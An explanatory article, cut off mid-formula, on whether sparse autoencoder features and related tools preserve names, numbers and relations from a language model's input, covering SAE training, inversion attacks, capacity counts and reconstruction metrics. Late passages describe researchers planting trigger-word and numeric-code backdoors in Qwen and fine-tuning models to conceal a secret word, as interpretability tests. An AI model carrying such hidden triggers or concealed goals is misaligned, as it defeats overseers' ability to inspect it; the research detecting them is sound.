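# Do Sparse Autoencoder Features Capture Fine-Grained Details of the Input in Language Models?

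## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what counts as capturing a detail?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. It converts each internal state, a long vector of numbers that nobody can read directly, into a short list of active features, then rebuilds an approximation of the vector from that list. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as programming code or French. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. They became popular in 2023 with very small language models, and by 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had scaled them up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (Shu, Wu et al., 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

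One feature in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) fires on "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". The natural label is "idioms", which is reasonable but leaves out which idiom the text contained. Missing such details doesn't matter for sorting documents by subject, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what a model has represented about one patient's appointment or one figure in a contract. Does an SAE's list of features keep the specific content of a text (its names, its numbers, who did what to whom) or only its general subject?

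### From text to activations

Take this sentence: "Dr Okafor told Maria that her 14 March appointment had moved from Leeds to Hull."

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Much of the evidence on SAEs comes from Gemma 2, a family of open models described in the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024). Its vocabulary has about 256,000 entries, and its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the model receives the "14" in a date as "1" and then "4" and has to combine them.

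The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. The smallest Gemma 2 model, 2B (roughly two billion parameters), has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers. The 9B model has 42 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, and the 27B model has 46 layers and vectors of 4,608 numbers.

Each layer reads a token's current vector and adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total of the token's original vector and these additions the residual stream. One part of each layer, attention, also moves information between tokens, so the vector at "Hull" can hold details about Leeds and Maria. Elhage and colleagues believe the residual stream often has room set aside for information about other tokens. Gemma 2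 predicts text from left to right, so the vector at "Leeds" cannot hold anything about Hull, and the whole fact about the move is not available before the end of the sentence.

### Why not read the neurons?

Reading an activation one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to read single numbers in the residual stream, where the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

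The usual explanation is superposition. A model has far fewer neurons than concepts to represent, but it can represent each concept as its own direction in activation space, a particular mixture of neurons, and these directions can overlap. The overlaps cause little interference as long as few concepts are active at once, and any given text involves only a few.

Bricken and colleagues give a second reason, using a toy calculation. Four equally common contexts each call for a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for context A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The second loss is lower, so training a model to predict text can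 favor neurons that respond to more than one context.

### What the autoencoder does

An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions. Write **x** for an activation with *n* numbers, and let the SAE have *M* features, with *M* much larger than *n*. The encoder computes a strength for every feature, and the decoder turns the strengths back into a vector:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

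Each row of the encoder matrix gives a score for how well the activation matches it. The function σ sets most scores to zero, and the rest form the feature code, which lists the active features and their strengths. Each column of the decoder matrix is one feature's direction. The reconstruction is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant offset.

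Training adjusts all of this to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, *S*, penalises codes that use many features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and number of features, sparser codes typically give worse reconstructions.

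The main variants differ in σ and *S*:

- A ReLU SAE, the original kind, zeroes negative scores and penalises the sum of the strengths (the L1 penalty), which has the side effect of shrinking the strengths of features that ought to be active.
- A TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled up in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the *K* highest scores on each token and needs no penalty.
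- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature, zeroes scores below it, leaves scores above it untouched, and penalises the number of active features (L0).

The L0 version makes it easy to see how a fine detail might be lost. Every active feature adds λ to the loss, however strong it is, so activating a feature on a token lowers the loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than λ. (Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for the thresholds, which is that training, on average, pushes each one towards the point where the error saved balances the penalty.) Suppose "Leeds" and "Hull" produce similar activations. One feature for English cities might reconstruct both tolerably well, and a separate feature for Hull would then lower the loss only if it removed more than λ of the small error that remained. Squared error depends only on the distance between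 vectors, so a remaining error of a given length counts the same whether it distinguishes two cities or is noise.

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about sixteen times as many tokens as a 16,384-feature SAE has features, so an SAE of that size cannot have a separate feature for every token, let alone for every person, place and date.

An SAE may still capture a detail if the detail changes the activation a lot, or if several general features together identify it. The training objective doesn't guarantee that details will be kept or lost, so researchers have to test for this.

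### Gemma Scope

Most of the checking has used one public collection. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for three layers of the 27B model. In the two smaller models they covered three sites per layer: the attention output, the output of the layer's other main component (the MLP), and the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. For the residual stream the coverage looks like this, with width meaning the number of features and layers numbered from zero:

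| Model | Layers | Widths |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | all 26 | 16k and 65k |
| | 12 | every doubling from 16k to 1M |
| | 5 and 19 | also 1M |
| Gemma 2 9B | all 42 | 16k and 131k |
| | 20 | every doubling from 16k to 1M |
| | 9 and 31 | also 1M |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10, 22, 34 | 131k |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 9, 20, 31 | 16k and 131k |

The average number of features active per token, L0, is also a choice, and the collection offers several values at each site. For layer 12 of the 2B model at a width of 262k, Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository lists SAEs with L0 values of 11, 21, 36, 67, 121 and 243. An average of 11 features per token leaves little room to represent Maria, the date and both cities. A result about "Gemma Scope SAEs" is therefore hard to interpret without the width and L0.

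The SAEs were trained on mostly English text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Gemma 1, the previous generation of models. The 16k SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, the 1M SAEs on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. The chat-version SAEs used the same documents with chat formatting around them. The dictionaries therefore reflect what is common in general text, and medical scheduling in Yorkshire is presumably a small part of that.

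In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers all sizes of the newer Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It uses a training technique called Matryoshka that is meant to fix some flaws of the first collection. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), gives widths of 16k and 256k at every layer, up to 1M at four layers of each model, and L0 targets between 10 and 150. Most published tests of detail still use the first collection because it has been around longer.

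### Five levels of detail

An SAE might capture some kinds of detail well and others badly. The sentence about Maria's appointment has at least five levels of detail.

| Level | In the example | An edit that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | medical appointments | make it a football fixture |
| Entity | Dr Okafor, Maria, Leeds, Hull | Maria becomes Priya |
| Exact value | 14 March | 14 becomes 15 |
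| Attribute | Leeds is in England | Leeds becomes Lille |
| Relation | who told whom; from where to where | swap Leeds and Hull |

Unlike the others, the attribute has to come from what the model learned in training, because the sentence never mentions England.

The swap in the last row is the hardest edit to detect. "Moved from Hull to Leeds" keeps the original's topic, people, date and words but gets Maria's destination wrong. Any method that only registers which words or subjects are present will treat the two sentences as identical.

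A fairer way to test whether the features capture which city is the destination is to compare the codes at the full stop. The token there is the same in both versions and the whole sentence comes before it, so any difference in the code has to come from what the model carried forward. The last word is a worse place to compare, because it is "Hull" in one version and "Leeds" in the other. Using the codes for all the tokens in order has a similar problem. Someone could notice that a Hull feature fires after a Leeds feature and infer the destination from English grammar, even if the features encoded only the two place names.

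### Three senses of "capture"

Bricken and colleagues set three criteria for a good decomposition: people can describe when each feature fires, they can describe its effect on later layers, and the features together account for much of what the layer does. An SAE could meet all three reasonably well and still lose a detail such as the date of an appointment. Two years later, McDougall and colleagues still saw no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality. Part of the difficulty is that "the SAE captures this detail" can mean at least three things.

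A detail is *recoverable from the full feature code* if some procedure, however opaque, can use the whole list of features and strengths to identify the detail correctly in new sentences. This criterion tests whether information about the detail passed through the encoder at all.

A detail is *carried by one or a few features* if a handful of features is enough to identify it. Gao and colleagues apply a strict version of this test to 61 yes-or-no properties of text. For each property, they fit a simple one-input classifier to every feature separately and keep the best result. They concede that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A poor score may only mean that the SAE's features match different properties from the ones people chose for the list.

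A detail is *legible from the labels* if a person who sees only the written descriptions of the active features, and how strongly each is active, can state the detail. Labels usually come from a language model. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains that this model receives a set of texts on which the feature fires and looks for a common description. This procedure favours general descriptions over specific ones, because it leaves out whatever differs between the texts.

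The gap between the full code and a few features appears even for topic-level properties, where one would expect single features to do best. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page on a public site for browsing features, reports how accurately the 16k SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of about 80, can be used to classify properties such as the subject of a news story or the language of a parliamentary speech. Average accuracy is 96% with all the features, 76% with the best single feature, and 88% with the best five. It takes fifty features to reach 95%.

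In the appointment example, suppose the code at the full stop contained only these four features. The numbers are invented, and a real code would be longer.

| Label | Strength, "from Leeds to Hull" | Strength, "from Hull to Leeds" |
|---|---|---|
| medical appointments | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| changes of plan | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| places in northern England (feature A) | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| places in northern England (feature B) | 2.6 | 4.3 |

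A classifier trained on enough sentences of this kind could learn that the destination is Hull when A is stronger than B, so the detail is recoverable from two features. In both cases, a person reading the labels sees an appointment, a change of plan, and northern England twice. The strengths differ, but the person can't tell from the labels what the difference means. If the same difference were spread thinly over forty features, the classifier could still find it, but the detail would no longer be in just a few features.

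In the two-feature case, a more precise label such as "destination in northern England" would help, if anyone knew to write it. Real features can have a similar problem. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every instance of "stop" gets a high score for this feature, but it omits the negation that the feature captures. A reader who trusted the label would conclude that the text was about stopping when it was about continuing.

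The full code can also preserve every detail in an activation without being useful. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate feature for each possible vector. But the feature for this sentence about Maria would then have nothing in common with the feature for a sentence about another patient whose appointment moved to Hull, and its label could only be the sentence itself.

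## How much detail do the activations hold, and could a sparse code carry it?

An SAE cannot keep a detail that the activation never held. In one strict sense, the vector at the full stop almost certainly does contain Maria's destination. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard transformer almost surely gives any two different texts different vectors at their last token.

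### Why two texts don't collide

Take two texts, *s* and *s′*, and write *r(s; θ)* for the last-token vector that a model with weights *θ* computes for *s*. The proof tracks the squared distance between the two vectors as the weights vary:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The two texts collide at any weights where *h* is zero. Every part of a standard transformer is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the weights, so *h* is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two texts. If the last tokens differ, the researchers choose weights that pass the last token's starting vector unchanged to the end. If the texts differ earlier, they choose weights that make an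 attention head attend to the first mismatch, so that the last vector depends on it.

Random initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, so they have zero probability of landing in a given set with no volume. This remains true after training, because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights but, outside a negligible set, cannot flatten a region with volume into one without.

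The theorem requires a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length, smooth activation functions and a finite number of training steps. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two vocabulary entries the same starting vector. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round, so experiments are needed to check the result in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, compared about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision in any model at any layer. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, against a collision threshold of 0.000001. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions.

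### Recovering the exact text

The same work includes an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a text exactly from the vectors at all of its positions. Each vector depends only on the tokens up to and including its position, so someone who knows the first nine tokens, for example, can try candidates for the tenth, run the model on each, and keep the one that reproduces the observed vector. SIPIT uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took more than an hour.

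SIPIT still finds the right token from noisy vectors if the error in each one is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors that any two candidate tokens would produce at that position. An SAE's reconstruction is a noisy copy of an activation, so the guarantee would cover it only where the reconstruction error was below that limit.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different method to invert GPT-2 Small. For each position, they started from an arbitrary input vector and adjusted it until the model's output matched the observed one, then looked up nearby real tokens and tested them. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token web prompts exactly when they tested up to 2,000 nearby tokens per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps. Most failures involved common function words, which have many close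 neighbors in the space of token vectors. The method recovered content words almost perfectly.

That is encouraging for names, but both methods use the vectors at every position, including "Hull", where the model has just read the word. Recovering a text from its last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this to future work.

### Being distinguishable is a weak standard

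Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe or an inversion method fails, the cause is not missing information. This is true, but it doesn't mean the information is in a readable form. Their theorem holds for randomly initialised weights, so an untrained network satisfies it as well as a trained one does. A cryptographic hash also gives practically every document its own code, but nobody can read a detail of the document, such as a destination, from the hash.

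The theorem guarantees that "from Leeds to Hull" and "from Hull to Leeds" produce different vectors at the full stop, but not that the difference is large or that it resembles the difference for another patient and pair of cities. Reading the destination from the vectors of new sentences requires both. In Słowikowski and Majewski's experiments, a correctly recovered token reproduced its vector with a squared error of around 10⁻¹¹, which suggests how small a difference an exact search can use. A simple classifier or a later layer of the model may not be able to use differences nearly that small.

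An SAE's feature code would probably pass the same test. With 70 features active, the code contains 70 real-valued strengths, and two different texts will hardly ever match exactly on all of them. *InversionView* (2024), which finds inputs that produce similar activations, sets a more useful standard. It counts information as present only if the activation is sufficiently sensitive to it, so a detail that barely changes the vector doesn't count.

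*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) tests how much text can be recovered from a single activation vector. It trains an adapter that turns a last-token activation into a few token-like vectors, which a second language model uses to reconstruct the original text. On 16-token passages from Wikipedia, this method recovered roughly half of the tokens. GPT-4.1-mini rated the reconstructions 0.86 to 0.92 out of 1 for preserving the topic, depending on the models, and 0.64 to 0.75 for preserving the entities. As passages grew from 8 to 64 tokens, the score for matching words fell from about 0.60 to 0.36, while the topic rating stayed relatively high.

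In one example, the original text was a list of 18 films submitted for Best Foreign Language Film at the 37th Academy Awards, but the rebuilt version had 14 films and the 80th Academy Awards. On short clinical summaries, which the adapter had not seen in training, the topic rating for one model was 0.64 and the entity rating was 0.48. The rebuilt text sometimes included made-up details, such as an implausible body mass index.

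None of these experiments used an SAE. The adapter worked from the whole activation and was trained to get the words right. A better decoder would presumably recover more, since every measure improved as Zhao and colleagues added training data, though with diminishing returns. Still, the Academy Awards example shows that the error people worry about with SAEs can occur without one.

### Counting the bits in a sparse code

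Perhaps a list of 70 features is simply too short to hold the details. This is easy to check. Take an SAE with 16,384 features, of which exactly 70 are active on a token, and ignore the strengths. Choosing one feature out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384. Choosing 70 of them one after another takes 980 bits, but the order doesn't matter, which saves log₂(70!) bits:

$$\log_2 \binom{16384}{70} \approx 70 \times 14 - \log_2(70!) \approx 980 - 333 \approx 647$$

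Specifying an arbitrary token from Gemma 2's vocabulary of 256,000 takes log₂(256,000), or about 18 bits. So the choice of active features alone could specify 36 arbitrary tokens. The sentence about Maria's appointment has roughly 20 tokens, and English is far more predictable than a string of arbitrary tokens.

Even distinguishing only "strong" from "weak" activations would add one bit per active feature. At the sparse end of Gemma Scope, an SAE with 262,144 features and 11 active can encode about 173 bits through which features are active, enough to specify nearly ten arbitrary tokens. With 243 active, it can encode about 2,800 bits this way.

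These are upper limits, because real features differ in how often they fire, and related ones tend to fire together. Uneven frequencies reduce the capacity surprisingly little. If 35 of the 70 active features always come from a group of 1,000 common ones and the other 35 from the rest, about 570 bits remain. Related features firing together could reduce it much more, but the details take few bits. Picking Maria out of 1,000 first names takes 10 bits, Okafor out of 100,000 surnames takes 17, the date takes 8 or 9, and two cities out of 1,000 take another 20, including one bit for the direction of the move. The total is about 55 bits, under a tenth of the theoretical capacity.

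Sparse activity can also carry text in practice. The attack in *SparSEEty* (2026) recovered prompts almost perfectly, including proper nouns, from the activity of about 100 of a model's own neurons.

The training loss is the more likely obstacle, since a sparse code has enough capacity for these details. A dictionary that encoded names and dates efficiently, by combining features like letters of an alphabet, would reconstruct activations badly, so training would disfavor it.

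The encoder can lose a detail even when the code has spare capacity. With 70 features active, at least 2,234 of the 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma 2 2B activation are orthogonal to all 70 encoder rows in use. A shift in the activation along these dimensions doesn't affect the code unless it is large enough to switch a feature on or off. If the difference between Leeds and Hull is small and lies mostly in these dimensions, the code will be nearly the same for both cities.

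Two SAEs with the same number of features, the same sparsity and almost the same error could therefore also preserve different things. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to exploit this. Its SAEs have 16,384 features, with a target of 32 active per token, and are trained on GPT-2 Small with an extra loss term that protects what simple readouts can extract from the activation. The rule was to give this term the smallest weight that reduced the damage to those readouts by at least 10% while keeping squared error within 1% of an ordinary SAE's. The paper notes that its guarantees apply to new readouts fitted to the reconstructions and don't imply that a concept will end up in a few features.

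### Has anyone rebuilt text from SAE features?

The direct test would be to give a text decoder only the feature code and check which names and numbers it recovers. No published study appears to have done this for the SAE features of a language model. One way to do it would be to train the Rep2Text adapter once on activations and once on feature codes from the same layer. Any difference in the entities recovered would then be due to the SAE.

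The nearest precedent, *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018), describes a text autoencoder that encodes a whole sentence using only *k* active units and then reconstructs it. At low values of *k*, it often failed to recover the exact meaning. In a version with *k* = 15, trained on image captions, one unit activated at full strength on captions that shared the word "laying" but described a man in bed with a gray cat, a man on a beach beside a surfboard, and cows in a lot near some cars. The result doesn't transfer directly to SAEs, which have to reconstruct activations rather than sentences, but it does show that a very sparse code can lose meaning even when the training objective rewards reproducing the wording itself.

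### Describing activations in prose

A newer method replaces the feature code with ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model as a pair. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's vector and writes a short description. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the layer under study, is trained to reproduce the original activation from the description alone.

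An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when given an activation, so training begins with examples. Another Claude model summarises snippets of text, and the verbalizer and reconstructor are both trained on pairs of summaries and activations. In the main loop, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the squared error is smaller, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial writing style keeps the text readable.

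Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by variance explained, the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction reproduces. Guessing the average activation every time scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. Variance explained was 0.3 to 0.4 after the practice stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training on three Claude models.

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text. The Anthropic team ran the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and had a smaller model extract each checkable claim and judge whether it was true. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about particular names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed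 roughly flat through training, even as the reconstructions improved.

Length doesn't explain this. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that descriptions from the publicly released verbalizers average 130 tokens, enough to quote the sentence about Maria six times. The reward is a better explanation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but removing a false claim on the right subject harmed it more than removing an unrelated one. The trends were noisy, but they suggest that naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty still moves the reconstructed vector partway to its target, so the reward favors keeping the claim.

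In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general argument that a good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that the description is true. The same holds for SAEs, which are trained without labels.

### Can better training fix the specifics?

Training can make the descriptions more accurate to some extent. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) worked with Qwen3-8B, an open model. After 500 rounds of normal training, they added 50 in which a language model judged the descriptions, rewarding verifiably true claims and penalising verifiably false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, and of their other measures only the ability to report artificially injected concepts got worse. But when they applied the same reward throughout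 training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. A verbalizer can raise its accuracy by getting more details right or by leaving them out, and we can't tell which has happened from an accuracy score alone.

They also found that more training on reconstruction can make the descriptions lose information. Two of their tests asked whether a description revealed the period in which a book was written, or a technique suited to the math problem the model was given. Scores on both rose early in training, then fell while reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation may contain such information, but that it helps reconstruction little and so is displaced by information that helps more. Scores on other tests hardly changed, and they suspect that the activation may hold little of the information those tests asked about.

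A more basic objection to tools of this kind is that they may be guessing the surrounding text and answering from that. Torrielli and colleagues call it the usual objection and cite Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) for it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, had already tested an earlier generation of verbalizers on questions such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer with access to Llama 3.1 8B's activations at every token averaged 64% correct. The same model, given only the text and the question, also averaged 64%. Li and colleagues then rebuilt the text from the activations and answered from that, which worked about as well as the verbalizer on most question types. When the verbalizer had knowledge that the target model lacked,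 it often answered from that knowledge.

Torrielli and colleagues have evidence that guessing the text can't fully explain the descriptions natural language autoencoders produce. They used models fine-tuned with other researchers' methods to conceal a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") and gave them identical prompts containing none of the three. The descriptions named a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same each time, the difference must have come from the activations.

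Text inversion, in which a verbalizer recovers the input text from an activation, is a problem for studying what a model thinks beyond its input. Recovering the text is the goal when studying input detail, but the verbalizer may guess plausible details instead. If it can decode only "Korean court records" from the activation, it will fill in a plausible king from its own knowledge, getting the theme right and the name wrong. The same errors would appear if the activation held the name clearly but the verbalizer had never learned to decode it.

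### Is the loss peculiar to SAEs?

One late-2026 experiment comes close to separating those two cases. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes a direction in the residual stream of Qwen3.6-27B and writes text that activates it strongly. As one test, they planted backdoors in Qwen using small add-ons to its weights. Each add-on reads Qwen's state along a single direction and fires on one trigger. Some triggers were words, such as "Norway" or "violin", and others were three-digit codes, such as 864.

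The add-ons for codes were precise, firing on 95.3% of new prompts containing their own code and 0.1% of prompts with other codes, rising to 4.5% for near misses. The direction must therefore separate 864 from most other numbers. When the text-writing model received these directions, it named the trigger word in 69% of samples but never the code. Searching ordinary documents for passages that activated the direction did a little better on codes, at 5%, and worse on words, at 49%. In this case, a single direction could detect the code in the activations, but the text-writing model could not name it.

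SAEs, whole-activation decoders and prose descriptions all give the subject of a text but lose its particulars, even though the prose descriptions are long enough to include a name. Some of the difficulty probably comes from the activations, where subject matter seems easier to read than exact values, and some from training with squared error, which SAEs and natural language autoencoders share.

SAEs may still lose additional detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features mostly supported their descriptions, but the agreement was hard to measure because the descriptions were often more specific than the broad concepts that features tend to capture. Many of the specific claims were false, so a more specific description was not necessarily more accurate. Some features are also fairly specific. In one of the paper's case studies, Claude Opus 4.6 calculated a sum as 491, received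 492 from a rigged calculator, and reported 491 anyway. The features involved included one for numbers ending in 91 and another for numbers ending in 92, which can distinguish 491 from 492 but not from 591. Measuring how much the SAE itself loses requires applying the same reader, such as a linear probe, to both the activation and the feature code and comparing the results.

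## What does reconstruction error say about lost detail?

Researchers usually judge an SAE by comparing each activation **x** with its reconstruction **x̂**. The decoder builds **x̂** from the feature code alone, so any detail recoverable from **x̂** must be in the code. If **x̂** matched **x** perfectly, the code would hold all the information in the activation. Real SAEs come close to a perfect match on some measures but fall well short on others.

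### Measuring the error

The simplest measure is the squared error from the training loss, averaged over many tokens. Its size depends on the scale of the model's activations, so variance explained compares it with the error from always guessing the mean activation x̄:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{E\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{E\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Other measures depend on what the model predicts. An experimenter runs the model on ordinary text, replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, and lets the later layers continue from there. The next-token loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The damage is the rise in this loss:

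$$\Delta L = L_{SAE} - L_{original}$$

The rise in loss ignores changes among the wrong answers. Suppose the model gives "Hull" a probability of 50% and "York" 40%, and the reconstruction moves the 40% from "York" to "football". If the next word is "Hull", the loss stays the same. KL divergence compares all the probabilities, *p* before the replacement and *q* after it, and is zero only if none of them has changed:

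$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Loss recovered puts the rise in loss on a scale where 1 means no damage and 0 means as much damage as deleting the activation, which in practice means replacing it with zeros. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used suite of tests for SAEs, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{deleted} - L_{SAE}}{L_{deleted} - L_{original}}$$

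These measures can conflict. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a type of SAE whose reconstructions give the model a lower next-token loss than its own activations do. Yet with 64 active features, its normalised squared error was nearly twice that of a TopK SAE (0.24 against 0.13), and its KL divergence was four and a half times as high. The paper attributes this to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that don't affect the next token. If so, the SAE could discard a patient's name whenever the next token doesn't depend on it.

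### A score of 0.99 on Gemma 2

Neuronpedia lists the following results for the 16k SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which has about 80 active features per token:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Next-token loss, original model | 2.94 |
| Next-token loss with the SAE | 3.05 |
| Next-token loss with the activation deleted | 12.44 |
| KL divergence with the SAE | 0.10 |
| KL divergence with the activation deleted | 10.06 |
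| Variance explained | 0.75 |
| Mean squared error | 1.54 |

Loss recovered is (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94) ≈ 0.99, which is nearly perfect, but the SAE misses a quarter of the variance. The squared error of 1.54 is an average per coordinate, and the activation has 2,304 coordinates, so a typical error vector is about √(1.54 × 2,304) ≈ 60 units long, compared with an average of 149 for the activations.

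The 0.11 rise in loss is also an average. The probability of the correct token could fall by about 10% everywhere. The same average would result if loss rose by 2.2 on 5% of tokens, which cuts the probability of the correct token to a ninth, and did not change on the rest. In the extreme case, loss could rise by 11 on 1% of tokens, making the correct token about 60,000 times less likely in those places.

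Suppose the SAE lost every detail like Maria's destination. If the text continued "She will have to travel to", the original model might give "Hull" a probability of 0.9, and the model with the SAE might split that probability equally between "Hull" and "Leeds". The loss on this token would rise by ln 2, or 0.69. If one token in a thousand depended on such a detail, the average loss would rise by 0.0007, which is less than 1% of the increase the SAE already causes. Loss recovered would fall by less than 0.0001.

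If the text never returned to the subject, the missing destination wouldn't affect the loss. Even if the model predicted "Hull" correctly, the code at the full stop might not contain the destination, because later layers can also attend to the reconstruction at the earlier "Hull" token.

### How bad is the baseline?

Deleting the activation gives Gemma 2 a loss of 12.44, about the same as if it assigned equal probability to all 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary (ln 256,000, or 12.45). Because this baseline is so bad, an SAE that raised the loss from 2.94 to 3.89 would still score 0.90, even though the typical probability of the right token would have fallen by a factor of 2.6.

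Gao and colleagues criticise the loss-recovered metric for this reason. Their SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million features, recovers 98.2% of the loss. They prefer to measure the compute needed to train an ordinary language model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. For this SAE, that was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The two figures are compatible because a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in compute.

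The compute comparison gives a better sense of how much damage an SAE does, but it requires a family of models trained with different amounts of compute. It also doesn't identify what the damaged model has lost. A GPT-4 that is bad at remembering names could have the same loss as one that is slightly worse at everything.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a baseline that replaces each activation with the average activation instead of zeros. The paper argues that zeros put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which exaggerates the effect of deletion. The average activation already reproduces the most common features and lacks only the finer, token-specific meaning. A high score is therefore harder to get with this baseline and comes closer to testing for detail, although it still averages over all tokens.

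Scores also vary with the layer and the text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k features and an L0 near 100 on task-specific prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of variance left unexplained ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. Anyone who wants to read details from specialised documents should measure the error on those documents, since an average over general text may greatly understate it.

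### Can a certificate help?

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn the loss comparison into a formal guarantee. They first run the SAE on calibration text and record which features fire. They then bound *R(M)*, the original model's expected loss on new text:

$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

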